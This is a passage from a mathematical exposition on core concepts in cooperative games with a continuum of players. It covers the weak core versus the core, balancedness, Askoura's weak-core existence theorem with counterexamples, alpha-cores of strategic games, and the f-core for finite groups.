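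The least core is still meaningful in a continuum. In the majority game, where any coalition with more than half of the population earns 1, paying everyone equally leaves no coalition more than 1/2 short. Any other density gives the poorest half less than 1/2, which makes the largest shortfall bigger. But the compactness argument for countably many players no longer works. With countably many players, every sequence of coalitions has a subsequence in which each player is eventually always in or always out. In [0, 1], coalitions made of every other interval converge, as the intervals shrink, only to the ideal coalition in which everyone takes part half-time. Schur's theorem, that weak and norm convergence are the same for sequences of measures on countably many players, does not extend to a continuum either, and the repeated patterns in the club game are a counterexample.

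## Games without side payments and the weak core

Without side payments, a coalition may be able to improve on an outcome only by giving some members arbitrarily small gains. The core therefore depends on how much we require a coalition to gain before it can block.

Recall that a coalition S of positive measure blocks an outcome h if some u in V(S) satisfies

u(t) > h(t) for almost every t in S.

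Rath and Yu (2018), in *The Weak α-Core of Large Games*, use the term "strongly blocks" when there is also an ε > 0 with

u(t) > h(t) + ε for almost every t in S.

The weak core contains the outcomes that no coalition strongly blocks. Since strong blocking is harder, the weak core contains the core.

Each coalition may use its own positive value of ε. If we fix ε in advance, we get the ε-core. *The Epsilon Core of a Large Replica Game* (Wooders, 1983) defines the ε-core in the same way for finite games. An outcome is in the weak core exactly when it is in the ε-core for every ε > 0. In a finite game the weak core equals the core, because the smallest of finitely many positive gains is positive.

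### When the two cores agree

The two cores are equal when utility is transferable, since a coalition can then spread its gain evenly. They are also equal if smaller coalitions can keep what larger ones secure for them. More precisely, suppose that whenever u is in V(S) and S′ ⊆ S has positive measure, the restriction of u to S′ is in V(S′). If S blocks h with u, let

Sₙ = {t in S : u(t) > h(t) + 1/n}.

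These sets grow with n, and their union is S up to a null set, so some Sₙ has positive measure. By assumption, Sₙ can secure the restriction of u, so it strongly blocks h with ε = 1/n. Every blocked outcome is therefore strongly blocked.

This assumption means that the members of S′ lose nothing when the rest of S leave. It fails in the club without side payments, where V(S) contains the functions with u ≤ μ(S). Let T = [0, 1], let μ be length, and let the outcome be h(t) = t. The whole population blocks h, because everyone could have utility 1. But the gain 1 − t shrinks to 0 as t approaches 1, and if the players who gain least leave, the club can give less utility to those who remain.

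No coalition strongly blocks h. If S did, almost every member t would satisfy t + ε < μ(S). Then S would lie in [0, μ(S) − ε) up to a null set, which is impossible because this interval is shorter than μ(S). So h is in the weak core, even though the outcome in which all have utility 1 would double average utility and be better for everyone except player 1.

### Balancedness for V

Scarf's condition for finite games extends directly to a measure space of players. Take finitely many coalitions S₁, …, Sₖ and weights wᵢ > 0 with

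w₁χ_{S₁} + … + wₖχ_{Sₖ} = χ_T

outside a null set. The game V is balanced if, for every such family, a function h on T is in V(T) whenever its restriction to each Sᵢ is in V(Sᵢ).

If V comes from a worth function v, this is the same as ordinary balancedness. Suppose first that v is balanced and that ∫_{Sᵢ} h dμ ≤ v(Sᵢ) for every i. Then

∫_T h dμ = Σ wᵢ ∫_{Sᵢ} h dμ ≤ Σ wᵢv(Sᵢ) ≤ v(T),

so h is in V(T). Conversely, if some family has Σ wᵢv(Sᵢ) > v(T), we can choose one whose indicator functions are linearly independent. We can then find a function h whose integral over each Sᵢ is exactly v(Sᵢ). Each coalition can secure its part of h, but h has a total above v(T), so V is not balanced.

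As in finite games, a game can have a nonempty core without being balanced.

### A balanced game with an empty core

Let T = (0, 1] and let μ be length. Any coalition can give its members at most 0. If S contains an initial interval (0, a], it has another option: it can give each player t in (0, a] up to

t(1 − a/2)

and its other members at most 0. A coalition may use any a for which it contains (0, a]. Shorter intervals are better for the players in them, but they leave more people with nothing.

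The game is balanced. Suppose every coalition in a balanced family can secure its part of h. If h ≤ 0 almost everywhere, T can secure it. Otherwise, some coalitions in the family use initial intervals. Let (0, a] be the longest of these. The coalition that uses it contains (0, a], so h(t) ≤ t(1 − a/2) there. Almost every player beyond a belongs to some coalition in the family, and none of these coalitions gives such a player more than 0. So T can secure h by using (0, a].

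The core is nevertheless empty, because every outcome is blocked by some initial interval. If T uses (0, a], the coalition (0, a/2] can give each member t(1 − a/4), which is more than t(1 − a/2). If T gives everyone at most 0, T can do better by using the whole interval, which gives each player t/2.

The gains from these objections vanish for players near 0. Suppose h ≥ 0 and S strongly blocks h with some ε. Then every member of S must get more than 0, which requires S to contain an initial interval. But no player t can get more than t, so the players with t < ε cannot gain ε. Hence every nonnegative outcome is in the weak core. In any other outcome, a group of positive measure has utilities below some −δ and can secure 0 instead, so no other outcome is in the weak core. The weak core includes the outcome in which everyone gets 0, although T could give each player t a utility of t/2.

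The sets V(S) in this game are closed under almost-everywhere convergence, comprehensive and bounded above, and V is superadditive. So a missing best outcome does not explain the empty core here, unlike in the earlier example, where V(T) was not closed.

### Changing the units of utility

The definition of the weak core compares gains with a common ε, so it depends on the units in which we measure each player's utility. In the last example, dividing player t's utility by t does not change anyone's preferences, so the game is still balanced and its core is still empty. But a coalition that uses (0, a] can now give every player in that interval 1 − a/2.

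The weak core is now empty too. If T uses (0, a], the coalition (0, a/2] can give each of its members 1 − a/4, which raises each member's payoff by at least a/4. If T gives everyone at most 0, T can raise every utility to at least 1/2. So a balanced game can have an empty weak core even if its payoffs are bounded above and its sets V(S) are closed.

Yet for every ε > 0 the ε-core is nonempty. Choose a ≤ 2ε, and let the players in (0, a] get 1 − a/2 and the others 0. Any coalition that improves on this must include players arbitrarily close to 0. Those players would get less than 1, so they would gain less than a/2 ≤ ε. The interval must shrink as ε tends to 0, and no single outcome works for every ε.

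Every outcome is still strongly blocked if we make the sets V(S) convex by letting coalitions also secure averages of their payoffs and limits of such averages. The game remains balanced, but each outcome stays below some constant c < 1. A short enough interval (0, b] can give its members 1 − b/2 > c, so it strongly blocks the outcome.

### Charges that support an outcome

The difference between the two kinds of blocking is closely related to the difference between charges and measures. Suppose V(S) is a convex set of bounded functions. Then S does not strongly block h exactly when there is a nonzero, nonnegative charge p on S that assigns zero to null sets and satisfies

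∫_S u dp ≤ ∫_S h dp for every u in V(S).

We can think of p as weighting the members of S so that no payoff they can secure has a higher weighted total than h. If p exists and u > h + ε almost everywhere on S, then ∫_S u dp ≥ ∫_S h dp + εp(S), which contradicts the inequality. Conversely, the functions that exceed h by at least some positive constant almost everywhere form an open convex set when we measure the distance between two functions by their largest difference, ignoring null sets. If V(S) does not meet this set, a separation theorem provides p.

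If p is countably additive, S cannot block h even with vanishing gains, because u > h almost everywhere would imply ∫_S u dp > ∫_S h dp. A charge that is not countably additive does not rule out such blocking. In the initial-interval game with the original units, the charge θ from the unanimity game, which puts all its weight arbitrarily close to 0, supports every nonnegative outcome for each coalition that contains an initial interval. Since no player t can get more than t, every payoff u satisfies ∫_S u dθ ≤ 0, but the players near 0 can still all gain a little.

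### Why Scarf's theorem does not carry over directly

Scarf's theorem is about vectors with finitely many entries. Shapley's 1972 proof, like Scarf's own, follows a path through a triangulated simplex. With a continuum of players, we can apply the theorem only to finite approximations and must then take a limit.

The reduction to finite games works for strong blocking. Suppose V is balanced, all payoffs have a common upper bound, and each V(S) is closed, comprehensive and contains the function 0. Any finite list of coalitions E₁, …, Eₖ divides T into finitely many pieces. Ignoring null pieces, we treat each piece as one player by considering only functions that are constant on every piece. The resulting finite game is balanced because V is, so by Scarf's theorem it has a core outcome. This outcome is a function h in V(T), constant on each piece, that no union of pieces can improve on with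 another function constant on each piece.

None of the coalitions Eᵢ strongly blocks h. Suppose Eᵢ could secure u > h + ε. Let v be the function that equals, on each piece, the greatest lower bound of u on that piece, ignoring null sets. By comprehensiveness, Eᵢ can also secure v, which is constant on each piece and still exceeds h by at least ε. This contradicts the choice of h. The argument fails for ordinary blocking because u can be greater than h everywhere on a piece and still have h as its greatest lower bound.

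So for every finite list of coalitions there is an outcome that none of them strongly blocks. To find one outcome that no coalition strongly blocks, we need compactness. If S strongly blocks h with a gain of ε, it also strongly blocks every outcome that differs from h by less than ε/2, with a gain of ε/2. The outcomes that S does not strongly block therefore form a closed set under uniform convergence. The weak core is nonempty if V(T) has a subset H that is compact under uniform convergence and contains, for each function in V(T), a function at least as large. Raising payoffs only makes blocking harder, so for every finite list of coalitions H contains an outcome that none of them strongly blocks. By compactness, H then contains an outcome that no coalition strongly blocks.

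In a finite game, closed and bounded sets of payoff vectors are compact, but closed and bounded sets of payoff functions on a continuum usually are not. Under weak convergence they often are, but the set of unblocked outcomes may then not be closed. For example, payoffs that alternate between 0 and 2 on shorter and shorter intervals converge weakly to the constant 1. If the coalition T can secure 3/2 for everyone, it strongly blocks the limit, but it cannot block any of the alternating outcomes with this payoff because half the players already have 2.

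Rath and Yu apply the same method to games in which payoffs depend on players' randomised actions. The set of possible action plans is compact. Rath and Yu assume that a small change in the plan changes all players' payoffs by uniformly small amounts, which makes the sets of unblocked plans closed. In the finite step, they use the total payoff on each piece and derive balancedness from a quasiconcavity assumption.

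### Theorems for general player spaces

In 1978 Tatsuro Ichiishi and Shlomo Weber studied the exact core for an arbitrary positive σ-finite measure space of players. A measure space is σ-finite if it is a union of countably many sets of finite measure, so its total measure may be infinite, as with length on the real line. Such spaces include finite and countable sets of players, atomless continua, and mixtures of large and small players. For a wide class of games, Ichiishi and Weber found several necessary and sufficient conditions for the core to be nonempty, and one that is only sufficient.

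Balancedness is not necessary for a nonempty core, even with finitely many players, so a full characterisation needs a different condition. *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025) describes one due to Arkadi Predtetchinski and Jean-Jacques Herings, called Π-balancedness, where Π is a correspondence chosen to suit the game. This condition is necessary and sufficient for a nonempty core when the payoffs that T can secure and that give each player at least what she can get alone form a nonempty compact set.

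Weber's next paper, *On ε-cores of balanced games* (1979), concerns approximate cores, which Shapley and Shubik introduced in 1966. According to Wooders, this paper and one by Ichiishi and Schäffer from the same year give conditions for approximate cores to be nonempty in games without side payments on measure spaces of players. She says both papers assume balancedness, using extensions of the concept by Kannai and Schmeidler. Askoura places Weber's result among those for a continuum of players, but the paper's index entry lists only finitely and countably many players. The entry is compatible with Wooders's description, since a countable set of players is also a measure space, but it does not support Askoura's classification.

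The player set is clearer for Weber's 1981 paper, *Some results on the weak core of a non-side-payment game*, whose index entry lists a continuum of players, balanced games and a nonemptiness theorem. Askoura credits this paper with introducing the weak core for such games, although "weak core" is already among the keywords for the 1979 paper. According to Askoura, Shapley and Shubik's earlier approximate cores were meant to handle nonconvex preferences in large finite economies, whereas Weber's definition suits a continuum of players and payoffs that are only upper semicontinuous, meaning that they may jump up at a limit but not down. The initial-interval game with rescaled utilities shows that the weak core can be empty even when the game is balanced in the sense above, the sets V(S) are closed and payoffs are bounded, so a nonemptiness theorem must assume more.

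Joachim Rosenmüller's 1975 work on large games predates these papers. Askoura lists it among studies of utility characteristic functions with a continuum of players.

Weber later returned to this literature in Haimanko, Le Breton and Weber (2003), *Voluntary Formation of Communities for the Provision of Public Projects*. They count only a few papers on cores with a continuum of players and note that most look for the right extension of balancedness. Their own model allows side payments and does not use balancedness. People have preferred locations along an interval and form communities, each of which pays for one public project. Each project has a fixed cost and a constant cost per user, and people also bear a cost that rises with their distance from the project. Haimanko and his co-authors use a limit argument to show that if a division into communities minimises the total cost, people can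 share the project costs so that no group gains by leaving.

Other extensions of Scarf's work start from players' strategies. Yang (2017), in *Some infinite-player generalizations of Scarf's theorem*, considers games with infinitely many players in which a coalition blocks only if it gains no matter what the outsiders do. If only finite coalitions can block, assumptions like Scarf's are enough for a nonempty core. Here too, the weak core requires stronger assumptions.

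## Cores of strategic games with a continuum of players

The theorems on V take as given what each coalition can secure. In a strategic game, we have to derive V from the actions the players can choose and how these affect everyone's payoffs. Each player chooses an action from a set A. A profile is a measurable function f from T to A, and U(t, f) is player t's payoff. We write (g, k) for the profile in which the members of S follow a plan g and the outsiders follow a plan k.

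The α-characteristic function counts only what S can guarantee. A function u on S belongs to V(S) if the members have a plan g such that, for every plan k of the outsiders,

U(t, (g, k)) ≥ u(t) for almost every t in S.

A coalition S blocks a profile h if S has a plan g that gives almost all its members more than their payoff U(t, h) under h, whatever the outsiders do. The α-core contains the profiles that no coalition blocks. For the weak core, blocking also requires the gain to exceed some ε > 0 that is the same for all members and all replies by the outsiders.

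Strong blocking means the same here as for V, because a coalition that always gains more than ε can secure the function U(t, h) + ε. Ordinary blocking can differ slightly, because a coalition may gain against every reply without a positive lower bound on the gain, and then V(S) contains nothing better than h.

Rath and Yu give an example with two actions. The first always pays 1/2, and the second pays 1 − q, where q is the share of the population that chooses it. If q > 1/2, the players who choose the second action get less than 1/2 and can block by switching to the first. If q ≤ 1/2, everybody already gets at least 1/2, so all members of a blocking coalition would have to choose the second action. But the outsiders could then choose it too, which would reduce the coalition's payoff to 0. The α-core therefore consists of all profiles with q ≤ 1/2. In a Nash equilibrium, q must be exactly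 1/2, because otherwise some player would gain by switching alone.

The outsiders would hurt themselves by crowding the road, but the α-core still requires a coalition to allow for that threat. Other concepts give coalitions more power. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no coalition can gain by changing its actions while the outsiders keep theirs. For the β-core, a coalition can adapt its plan to what the outsiders do. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis (2025), in *Non-emptiness of the alpha-core*, note that strong equilibria often do not exist and that Scarf found it easy to construct games with an empty β-core.

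### Askoura's theorem

Askoura published an existence theorem for the weak core in 2017 and a corrected version in 2019. The players form a probability space, which may have atoms, and the action set A is convex and compact, like [0, 1]. The theorem has three conditions:

- *Integrable bounds.* U(t, f) is measurable in t for every f, and some integrable function ψ satisfies |U(t, f)| ≤ ψ(t) for all t and f.
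- *Concavity.* U(t, f) is concave in f for every t.
- *Uniform upper semicontinuity.* For every profile f and every ε > 0, f has a neighbourhood in which every profile f′ satisfies U(t, f′) < U(t, f) + ε for all players t.

Under these conditions, the weak core is nonempty.

Neighbourhoods here are those of a weak topology in which the profiles form a compact set. For A = [0, 1], profiles converge if their integrals over every coalition converge.

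The third condition requires one neighbourhood to work for all players at once. It holds if there are finitely many players and each payoff is upper semicontinuous, since we can intersect the players' neighbourhoods. Askoura shows that it also holds if T is a compact space, such as [0, 1], and U is jointly upper semicontinuous in t and f, and continuous in t.

Payoffs of the form U(t, f) do not depend separately on a player's own action. If the population is atomless, a single player can change f only on a null set, so every profile is a Nash equilibrium. Only coalitions of positive measure can affect anyone's payoff.

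### From finitely many cells to a continuum

The proof begins with a finite list of coalitions that includes T. These coalitions cut T into disjoint cells K₁, …, Kₘ of positive measure, ignoring null sets. Each cell becomes one player, who chooses the actions of all its members and receives their total payoff,

∫_{Kⱼ} U(t, f) dμ(t).

Members of a cell can take different actions, so each coalition on the list keeps all its original plans. The total payoffs are concave because the individual payoffs are, and upper semicontinuous because moving from f to a nearby profile raises the total of Kⱼ by at most εμ(Kⱼ).

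Scarf proved in 1971 that a game with finitely many players has a nonempty α-core if its strategy sets are convex and compact and its payoffs are continuous and quasi-concave. Quasi-concavity means that a mixture of strategy profiles never gives a player less than the worst of those profiles would. Scarf showed that the α-characteristic function of such a game is balanced, so his 1967 theorem applies.

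To check balancedness, suppose each coalition S in a balanced family has a plan g^S that guarantees yᵢ to each member i. Let every player j use the average

xⱼ = Σ_{S∋j} w_S g^S_j.

We need to show that each player i gets at least yᵢ from x. For every other player j, let zⱼ be the weighted average of j's actions in the plans of the coalitions that contain j but not i. For each coalition S that contains i, consider the profile in which S follows g^S and every outsider j plays zⱼ. Player i gets at least yᵢ in each of these profiles. The average of these profiles, with weights w_S, is x, because the coalitions containing i but not j have the same total weight as those containing j but not i. By quasi-concavity, i gets at least yᵢ from x.

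Askoura's payoffs are only upper semicontinuous, so the players outside a coalition may have no reply that is worst for it, and the coalition's gain may be positive against every reply without having a positive lower bound. Scarf's argument then gives a profile in the weak core of the finite game, not necessarily in its α-core. The abstract of Askoura's 2017 paper refers to α-cores of finite games, which the 2019 version changes to weak cores.

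Scarf's theorem requires only quasi-concavity, but the proof uses concavity because a sum of quasi-concave functions need not be quasi-concave. Rath and Yu avoid this problem in their theorem on randomised actions by assuming directly that every coalition's total payoff is quasi-concave.

Each finite list π of coalitions now has a profile h_π in the weak core of its finite game. As the lists grow to include more and more coalitions, compactness gives a subnet of these profiles that converges to some profile h. Suppose a coalition E strongly blocks h with a plan g and a gain of ε. For h_π close enough to h, the third condition gives

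U(t, h_π) < U(t, h) + ε/2 for all t.

So g gives almost every member of E at least ε/2 more than h_π does, whatever the outsiders do. We can choose π so that it also contains E, which makes E a union of cells. Each of these cells Kⱼ gains at least (ε/2)μ(Kⱼ) in total. Since there are finitely many cells, their gains have a positive minimum, so the cells together strongly block h_π in the finite game. This contradicts the choice of h_π, so h is in the weak core.

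### Two games on the unit interval

Askoura gives two examples that differ by a single factor of t. Let T = A = [0, 1], with length as the measure. For t > 0, write

m(t, f) = (1/t)∫₀ᵗ f(s) ds

for the average action of the players below t, and let M(t, f) be the supremum of m(s, f) over 0 < s ≤ t. In the first game, player t's payoff is

U(t, f) = min { m(t, f), (1 − M(t, f))·(1 − t)/t }.

Player 0 gets 1, but she is null. Players want those below them to choose high actions, but if the averages near 0 come arbitrarily close to 1, then M = 1 and everybody's payoff is 0. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. They are concave in f because m is linear and M, as a supremum of linear functions, is convex.

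The third condition fails at the profile f = 0, where every player t > 0 gets 0. Let the players in [0, 1/n] choose 1/2 and the others 0. As n grows, these profiles converge to 0, and each fixed player's payoff tends to 0. But for every n ≥ 2, the players in (0, 1/n] get 1/2, so no neighbourhood of 0 keeps all players' payoffs below 1/2.

The weak core of this game is empty. Take any profile f, and suppose first that the averages m(t, f) come arbitrarily close to 1 as t tends to 0. Then all players above 0 get 0. If the players in (0, 1/2] choose 1/2, each of them gets 1/2. The other players cannot prevent this, because a player's payoff depends only on the actions of the players below her.

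Otherwise, some α < 1 satisfies m(t, f) < α for all t below some t₀, so these players get less than α. Choose a < t₀ with 1 − a > α, and let the players in (0, a] all choose 1 − a. Then m and M are both 1 − a for these players, and the second term in the minimum is

a(1 − t)/t ≥ 1 − t ≥ 1 − a.

Every member gets 1 − a and gains at least 1 − a − α. As in the initial-interval game with rescaled utilities, the members of a shorter interval can always get more.

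In the second game, the first term is t·m(t, f) instead of m(t, f):

U(t, f) = min { ∫₀ᵗ f(s) ds, (1 − M(t, f))·(1 − t)/t },

with U(0, f) = 0. Nobody below t can now get more than t, so payoffs near 0 cannot jump by much, and all the conditions of the theorem hold. But the α-core is empty. If all players get 0 because the averages near 0 approach 1, the coalition (0, 1/2] can again choose 1/2, which gives player t a payoff of t/2. Otherwise, m(t, f) < α < 1 near 0. Choose c between α and 1. If the players in a short interval (0, a] all choose c, the first term is the smaller one, and player t gets ct, compared with less than αt before.

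These gains shrink to 0 with t, so they do not count for the weak core. Askoura's theorem applies to this game, but every profile is in the weak core. If a coalition strongly blocked h with a gain of ε, it would contain almost no players in (0, ε], because their payoffs lie between 0 and ε. But the players in (0, ε] could then all choose 1, which makes M = 1 and gives everybody 0. The weak core therefore includes the profile f = 0, in which everyone gets 0, although almost everyone would do better if all players chose 1/2.

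### When a player's own action matters

Many models with a large population use payoffs W(t, a, p), where a is player t's own action and p is the distribution of actions in the population. Ali Khan and Yeneng Sun showed in 1995 that such a game has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies if the population is atomless, there are at most countably many actions, and payoffs are continuous in a and p and suitably measurable in t. Askoura's third example satisfies these conditions but has an empty weak core.

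It has four actions, 0 to 3, and three groups of equal size that together make up almost the whole population. (The few remaining players have payoffs that connect those of the groups continuously.) Ignoring a constant factor, the basic payoffs are these:

| What players do | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everyone plays 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | groups 1 and 2, by playing 1 |
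| at least two groups' worth of players play 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | groups 1 and 3, by playing 2 |
| at least two groups' worth play 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | groups 2 and 3, by playing 3 |
| at least two groups' worth play 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | everyone, by playing 0 |

A player gets a row's payoff only if she plays that row's action. Each objection raises every member's payoff by at least 1, and outsiders cannot stop it, because any two groups are large enough to bring about the situation in the corresponding row.

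To make payoffs continuous, let P_a be the set of distributions that fit the row for action a, and let D be the smallest distance between any two of these sets. A player who plays a gets her payoff in that row multiplied by

D/2 − (distance from p to P_a).

This is concave in p for each action. No distribution is closer than D/2 to two of the sets, so every profile gives the players at most D/2 times the payoffs in a single row. The coalition in the last column can guarantee D/2 times the payoffs in the next row (or in the first row, if the current row is the last), so it gains at least D/2 per member. If p is not close to any of the sets, nobody gets more than 0, and everyone gains if all play 0.

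Everyone playing 0 is nevertheless a Nash equilibrium. A single player who switches does not change p, which remains at least D away from the other sets, so her new payoff is at most 0. Groups 1 and 2 can gain only by switching together.

The game is also not balanced. The three pairs of groups, each with weight 1/2, form a balanced collection. Each pair can secure its part of the payoffs (3, 1, 1), again ignoring the factor D/2, but no row gives all three groups that much. Concavity in p does not make the game balanced, because each player's payoff also depends on her own action, and the four actions cannot be averaged.

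The weak core is nonempty if we remove this dependence. Askoura (2011), in *The weak-core of a game in normal form*, proved this for payoffs W(t, p) that are concave in the distribution p and satisfy some continuity conditions. The action set need not be convex, because an atomless population can produce an equal mixture of two distributions without randomising if half the players of every kind follow each plan.

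The 2017 theorem does not include this earlier result, because a payoff can be concave in p but not in f. For example, with actions in [0, 1], the population average of (a − 1/2)² is linear in p but convex in the profile f. Mixing a profile of zeros equally with a profile of ones gives the constant profile 1/2, which lowers the average from 1/4 to 0.

Rath and Yu study congestion games in which a player's payoff depends only on her action and the share of the population that chooses it, and never rises with that share. The road example is such a game. Every Nash equilibrium of such a game is a strong Nash equilibrium. Suppose a coalition E could gain by deviating from an equilibrium while outsiders kept their actions. Each action that its members now choose must have become less crowded, since otherwise a member could have gained by switching to it alone. But all of E now chooses these actions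 and no outsider has left them, so their total share cannot have fallen.

A strong Nash equilibrium is in the α-core, because a coalition that can gain whatever the outsiders do can also gain when they keep their equilibrium strategies. Congestion games with countably many actions have a strong Nash equilibrium, so their α-core is nonempty without the approximation by ε. With uncountably many actions, Rath and Yu need an extra condition on the player space to ensure that a Nash equilibrium exists.

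In general, the set of Nash equilibria and the core can have no elements in common. Rath and Yu describe a game with three actions and two Nash equilibria. In the better equilibrium, players below 1/2 get 1/2 and each player t above 1/2 gets t. If the lower half instead played the third action, every player's payoff would rise by at least 1/4, so neither equilibrium is in the weak core. The resulting profile is in the α-core but is not an equilibrium.

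### Finite coalitions and other infinite sets of players

Yang's 2017 theorem on finite coalitions needs no measure on the players. Finitely many finite coalitions involve only finitely many players, so if we treat everyone else as one more player with a constant payoff, Scarf's theorem gives a profile that none of these coalitions blocks. When payoffs are continuous, the profiles that a given finite coalition does not block form a closed set, so by compactness some profile is unblocked by every finite coalition.

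As Song and Guo (2022) restate it in *On Existence of α-Core Solutions for Games with Finite or Infinite Players*, Yang's theorem for the weak core also assumes that the players form a compact space. Yang shows that the weak core then equals the α-core in which only closed sets of players can block. Positive gains that vary continuously across a compact set of players have a positive minimum.

Continuity is a strong requirement here because a profile is a point in a product with one factor for each player. In the product topology, a continuous payoff depends on only finitely many players' actions, up to an arbitrarily small error. The average action of a continuum of players is not continuous in this topology, since changing the actions of all but finitely many players can change it completely. These results therefore do not replace Askoura's theorem.

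Song and Guo also state an existence theorem for the α-core itself with infinitely many players. They assume that if a coalition blocks a profile with some plan, the same plan also blocks all nearby profiles. In the proof, they choose one blocking coalition for each profile and treat that choice as constant across nearby profiles, which does not follow from the assumption.

When payoffs are continuous and quasi-concave, another argument shows that some profile is unblocked. If every profile were blocked, then by compactness finitely many coalitions, each with finitely many plans, would block them all. We divide the players into cells as before, and one representative of each cell chooses the cell's actions according to her own payoff. By Scarf's theorem, this finite game has an unblocked profile. But one of the coalitions has a plan that blocks this profile and benefits all its members, including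 the representatives. The representatives could therefore block the profile in the finite game, which is a contradiction.

### Preferences without utility functions

In 1992, Atsushi Kajii extended Scarf's theorem to games with finitely many players whose preferences need not be complete or transitive. In his proof, he measures how strongly a player prefers profile y to profile x by the distance from the pair (x, y) to the nearest pair in which she does not prefer the second profile to the first. This distance, a "pseudo-utility", is positive exactly when she prefers y to x.

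Kajii required the strategy sets to be compact in a norm topology. This seriously restricts the method of cells, because a cell's strategies are functions, and sets of functions are often compact only in a weak topology. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis removed the restriction for games with finitely many players, in a paper first drafted in 2010. They also allowed a coalition's feasible plans to depend on the current profile.

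Under such constraints, the core depends on which threats outsiders can make. In an exchange economy, for example, we may limit outsiders to bundles they can obtain from their own endowments. This makes blocking easier, and a 1994 example by Chris Holly shows that the core can then be empty with just three traders.

For infinitely many players, Yang (2018), in *Some generalizations of Kajii's theorem to games with infinitely many players*, proves the counterparts of his 2017 results without ordered preferences. Yang and Zhang (2020) treat a continuum of agents in *A weak α-core existence theorem of games with nonordered preferences*. They extend Kajii's theorem to more general strategy spaces and then prove that the weak core is nonempty.

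Other papers apply pseudo-utilities to games with constraints. *The weak α-core of exchange economies with a continuum of players* (Yang, 2020) proves that the weak α-core exists for exchange economies. *A weak α-core existence theorem of generalized games with infinitely many players* (Yang and Song, 2022) proves the same for generalized games, in which the feasible strategies may depend on what others do.

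Yang (2023), in *The Weak Hybrid Equilibria of an Exchange Economy*, relaxes the assumption that all players can cooperate by dividing a continuum of traders into finitely many groups and allowing coalitions only within a group. A blocking coalition must gain no matter what the rest of its group does, but it takes the behaviour of the other groups as given. The existence proof again divides the population into cells and adds up utilities within each.

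### Asymmetric information

In some work on the α-core, the continuum consists of states of the world or types of private information instead of players. In 2013, Askoura and two co-authors proved that the α-core is nonempty for games with finitely many players whose private types come from nonatomic spaces, without assuming that expected payoffs are concave. *Cooperative equilibria of finite games with incomplete information* (Noguchi, 2014) builds on this result and adapts Scarf's method to prove a similar one for pure strategies.

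Noguchi's *Alpha cores of games with nonatomic asymmetric information* (2018) considers a continuum of states. Players agree on a contract before they receive their private information, and each player's actions under the contract can depend only on what she will know. If their information is nonatomic and independent, the α-core contains a contract in pure strategies. The proof uses a version of Lyapunov's theorem adapted to these limits on information. Atomless information makes randomisation unnecessary here, much as an atomless population makes part-time work unnecessary.

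Players can also negotiate at the interim stage, after they have learned something. Askoura (2019), which first appeared in 2015, defines a weak core for this stage, where coalitions can make agreements conditional on events that are common knowledge among their members.

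## Cores when only finite groups can form

In Yang's theorem on finite coalitions, only finite groups can block, but an outcome is still a profile of actions for the whole population. In *The core of a game with a continuum of players*, by Mamoru Kaneko and Myrna Wooders, finite groups must also produce the outcome. Kaneko and Wooders objected to coalitions of positive measure because marriages, firms and most trades involve only a few people, and in Aumann's model such groups have measure zero and can't block.

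The new model keeps the atomless population, so no finite group can affect a total. But as Wooders explains in *Large Games and Economies with Effective Small Groups* (1994), two players are the same size relative to each other and can meet face to face. If a couple earns 1, its members can divide that 1 between them. A player's payoff x(t) is therefore an actual amount, whereas payoffs in earlier sections were densities, or rates per unit of population.

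### Partitions that respect the numbers

Not every partition into finite groups makes sense, because some match sets of players with different measures. Let T = [0, 3), with length as the measure μ. Players in [0, 1) are girls and players in [1, 3) are boys. If girl i pairs with boy 1 + 2i, everyone has exactly one partner, although there are twice as many boys as girls. The girls in [0, 1/2), for example, are paired with the boys in [1, 2), a set with twice the measure. If girl i pairs with boy 1 + i instead, any set of girls has the same measure as the set of their partners, and the boys in [2, 3) stay single.

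Kaneko and Wooders allow only measurement-consistent partitions. For each k, the players in groups of k members must form a measurable set that splits into a set of first members, a set of second members and so on. The maps from each first member to the other members of her group must be one-to-one and preserve measure. Wooders (2014), in *A Mini-course on Coalitions and Clubs; Part 2*, compares this with a Canadian census in which every household listed a first person, a second person and so on. Four-person households in Toronto must contain as many second persons as first persons.

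With finitely many types of player, we only need to count. Let nᵢ be the measure of the players of type i, and describe a finite group by its profile f = (f₁, …, fₘ), where fᵢ is the number of members of type i. If w(f) ≥ 0 is the measure of first members of groups with profile f, consistency means that

Σ_f w(f)fᵢ = nᵢ for every type i.

In the example, n = (1, 2), and pairing i with 1 + i gives w(1, 1) = 1 and w(0, 1) = 1. Not everybody can be in a couple, because w(1, 1) would then have to equal both 1 and 2.

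These equations resemble the condition for balancing weights in a finite game. A weight of 1/2 there meant that a coalition worked half-time. Here the weights are the numbers of groups of each kind, and every player works full-time in one group.

### The definition of the f-core

Each finite group S has a worth v(S) or, without side payments, a set V(S) of payoff vectors. A payoff function x is exactly feasible if, in some measurement-consistent partition, every group can secure the payoffs that x gives its members. It is feasible if, for every ε > 0, some exactly feasible function is within ε of x for all but a fraction ε of the players. The f-core is the set of feasible x for which we can remove a null set of players so that no finite group of the remaining players can give all its members more than x does.

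Suppose each couple in the example earns 1 and a single player earns 0. Some boys have to stay single and get 0. If a girl got less than 1, she and a single boy could form a couple and both gain. So the f-core gives each girl 1 and each boy 0.

If any two of three players can earn 1 together, and all three together also earn 1, the game has an empty core. With a continuum of such players, everyone can join a pair and get 1/2. No other pair can do better, and any three players already have 3/2 between them, more than the 1 they could earn as a group, so this outcome is in the f-core.

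The definition ignores null sets, so it may seem odd that a null group can block. Hammond (1998), in *On f-Core Equivalence with General Widespread Externalities*, addresses this with a stricter kind of objection, which consists of sets S₁, …, Sₘ of positive measure and whole numbers k₁, …, kₘ such that every finite group with exactly kⱼ members from each Sⱼ can improve on the outcome. A positive fraction of the population could then gain by forming many such groups. An objection by an isolated couple does not rule out the outcome, because we can remove the couple as part of a null set.

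In Wooders's survey, the players differ in productivity. The women are the points of [0, 1) and the men those of [1, 3), and a marriage between woman i and man j earns i + j. The f-core payoffs are

- 2 + i for woman i,
- 0 for man j if j < 2,
- j − 2 for man j if j ≥ 2.

Only the more productive half of the men marry. A man with index just below 2 would accept a payoff near zero to marry, so woman i can get 2 + i or arbitrarily close to it. If she marries a man j ≥ 2, he gets j − 2. It doesn't matter which of these men she marries, since their payoffs add up to what the couple earns.

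### Why the definition needs a limit

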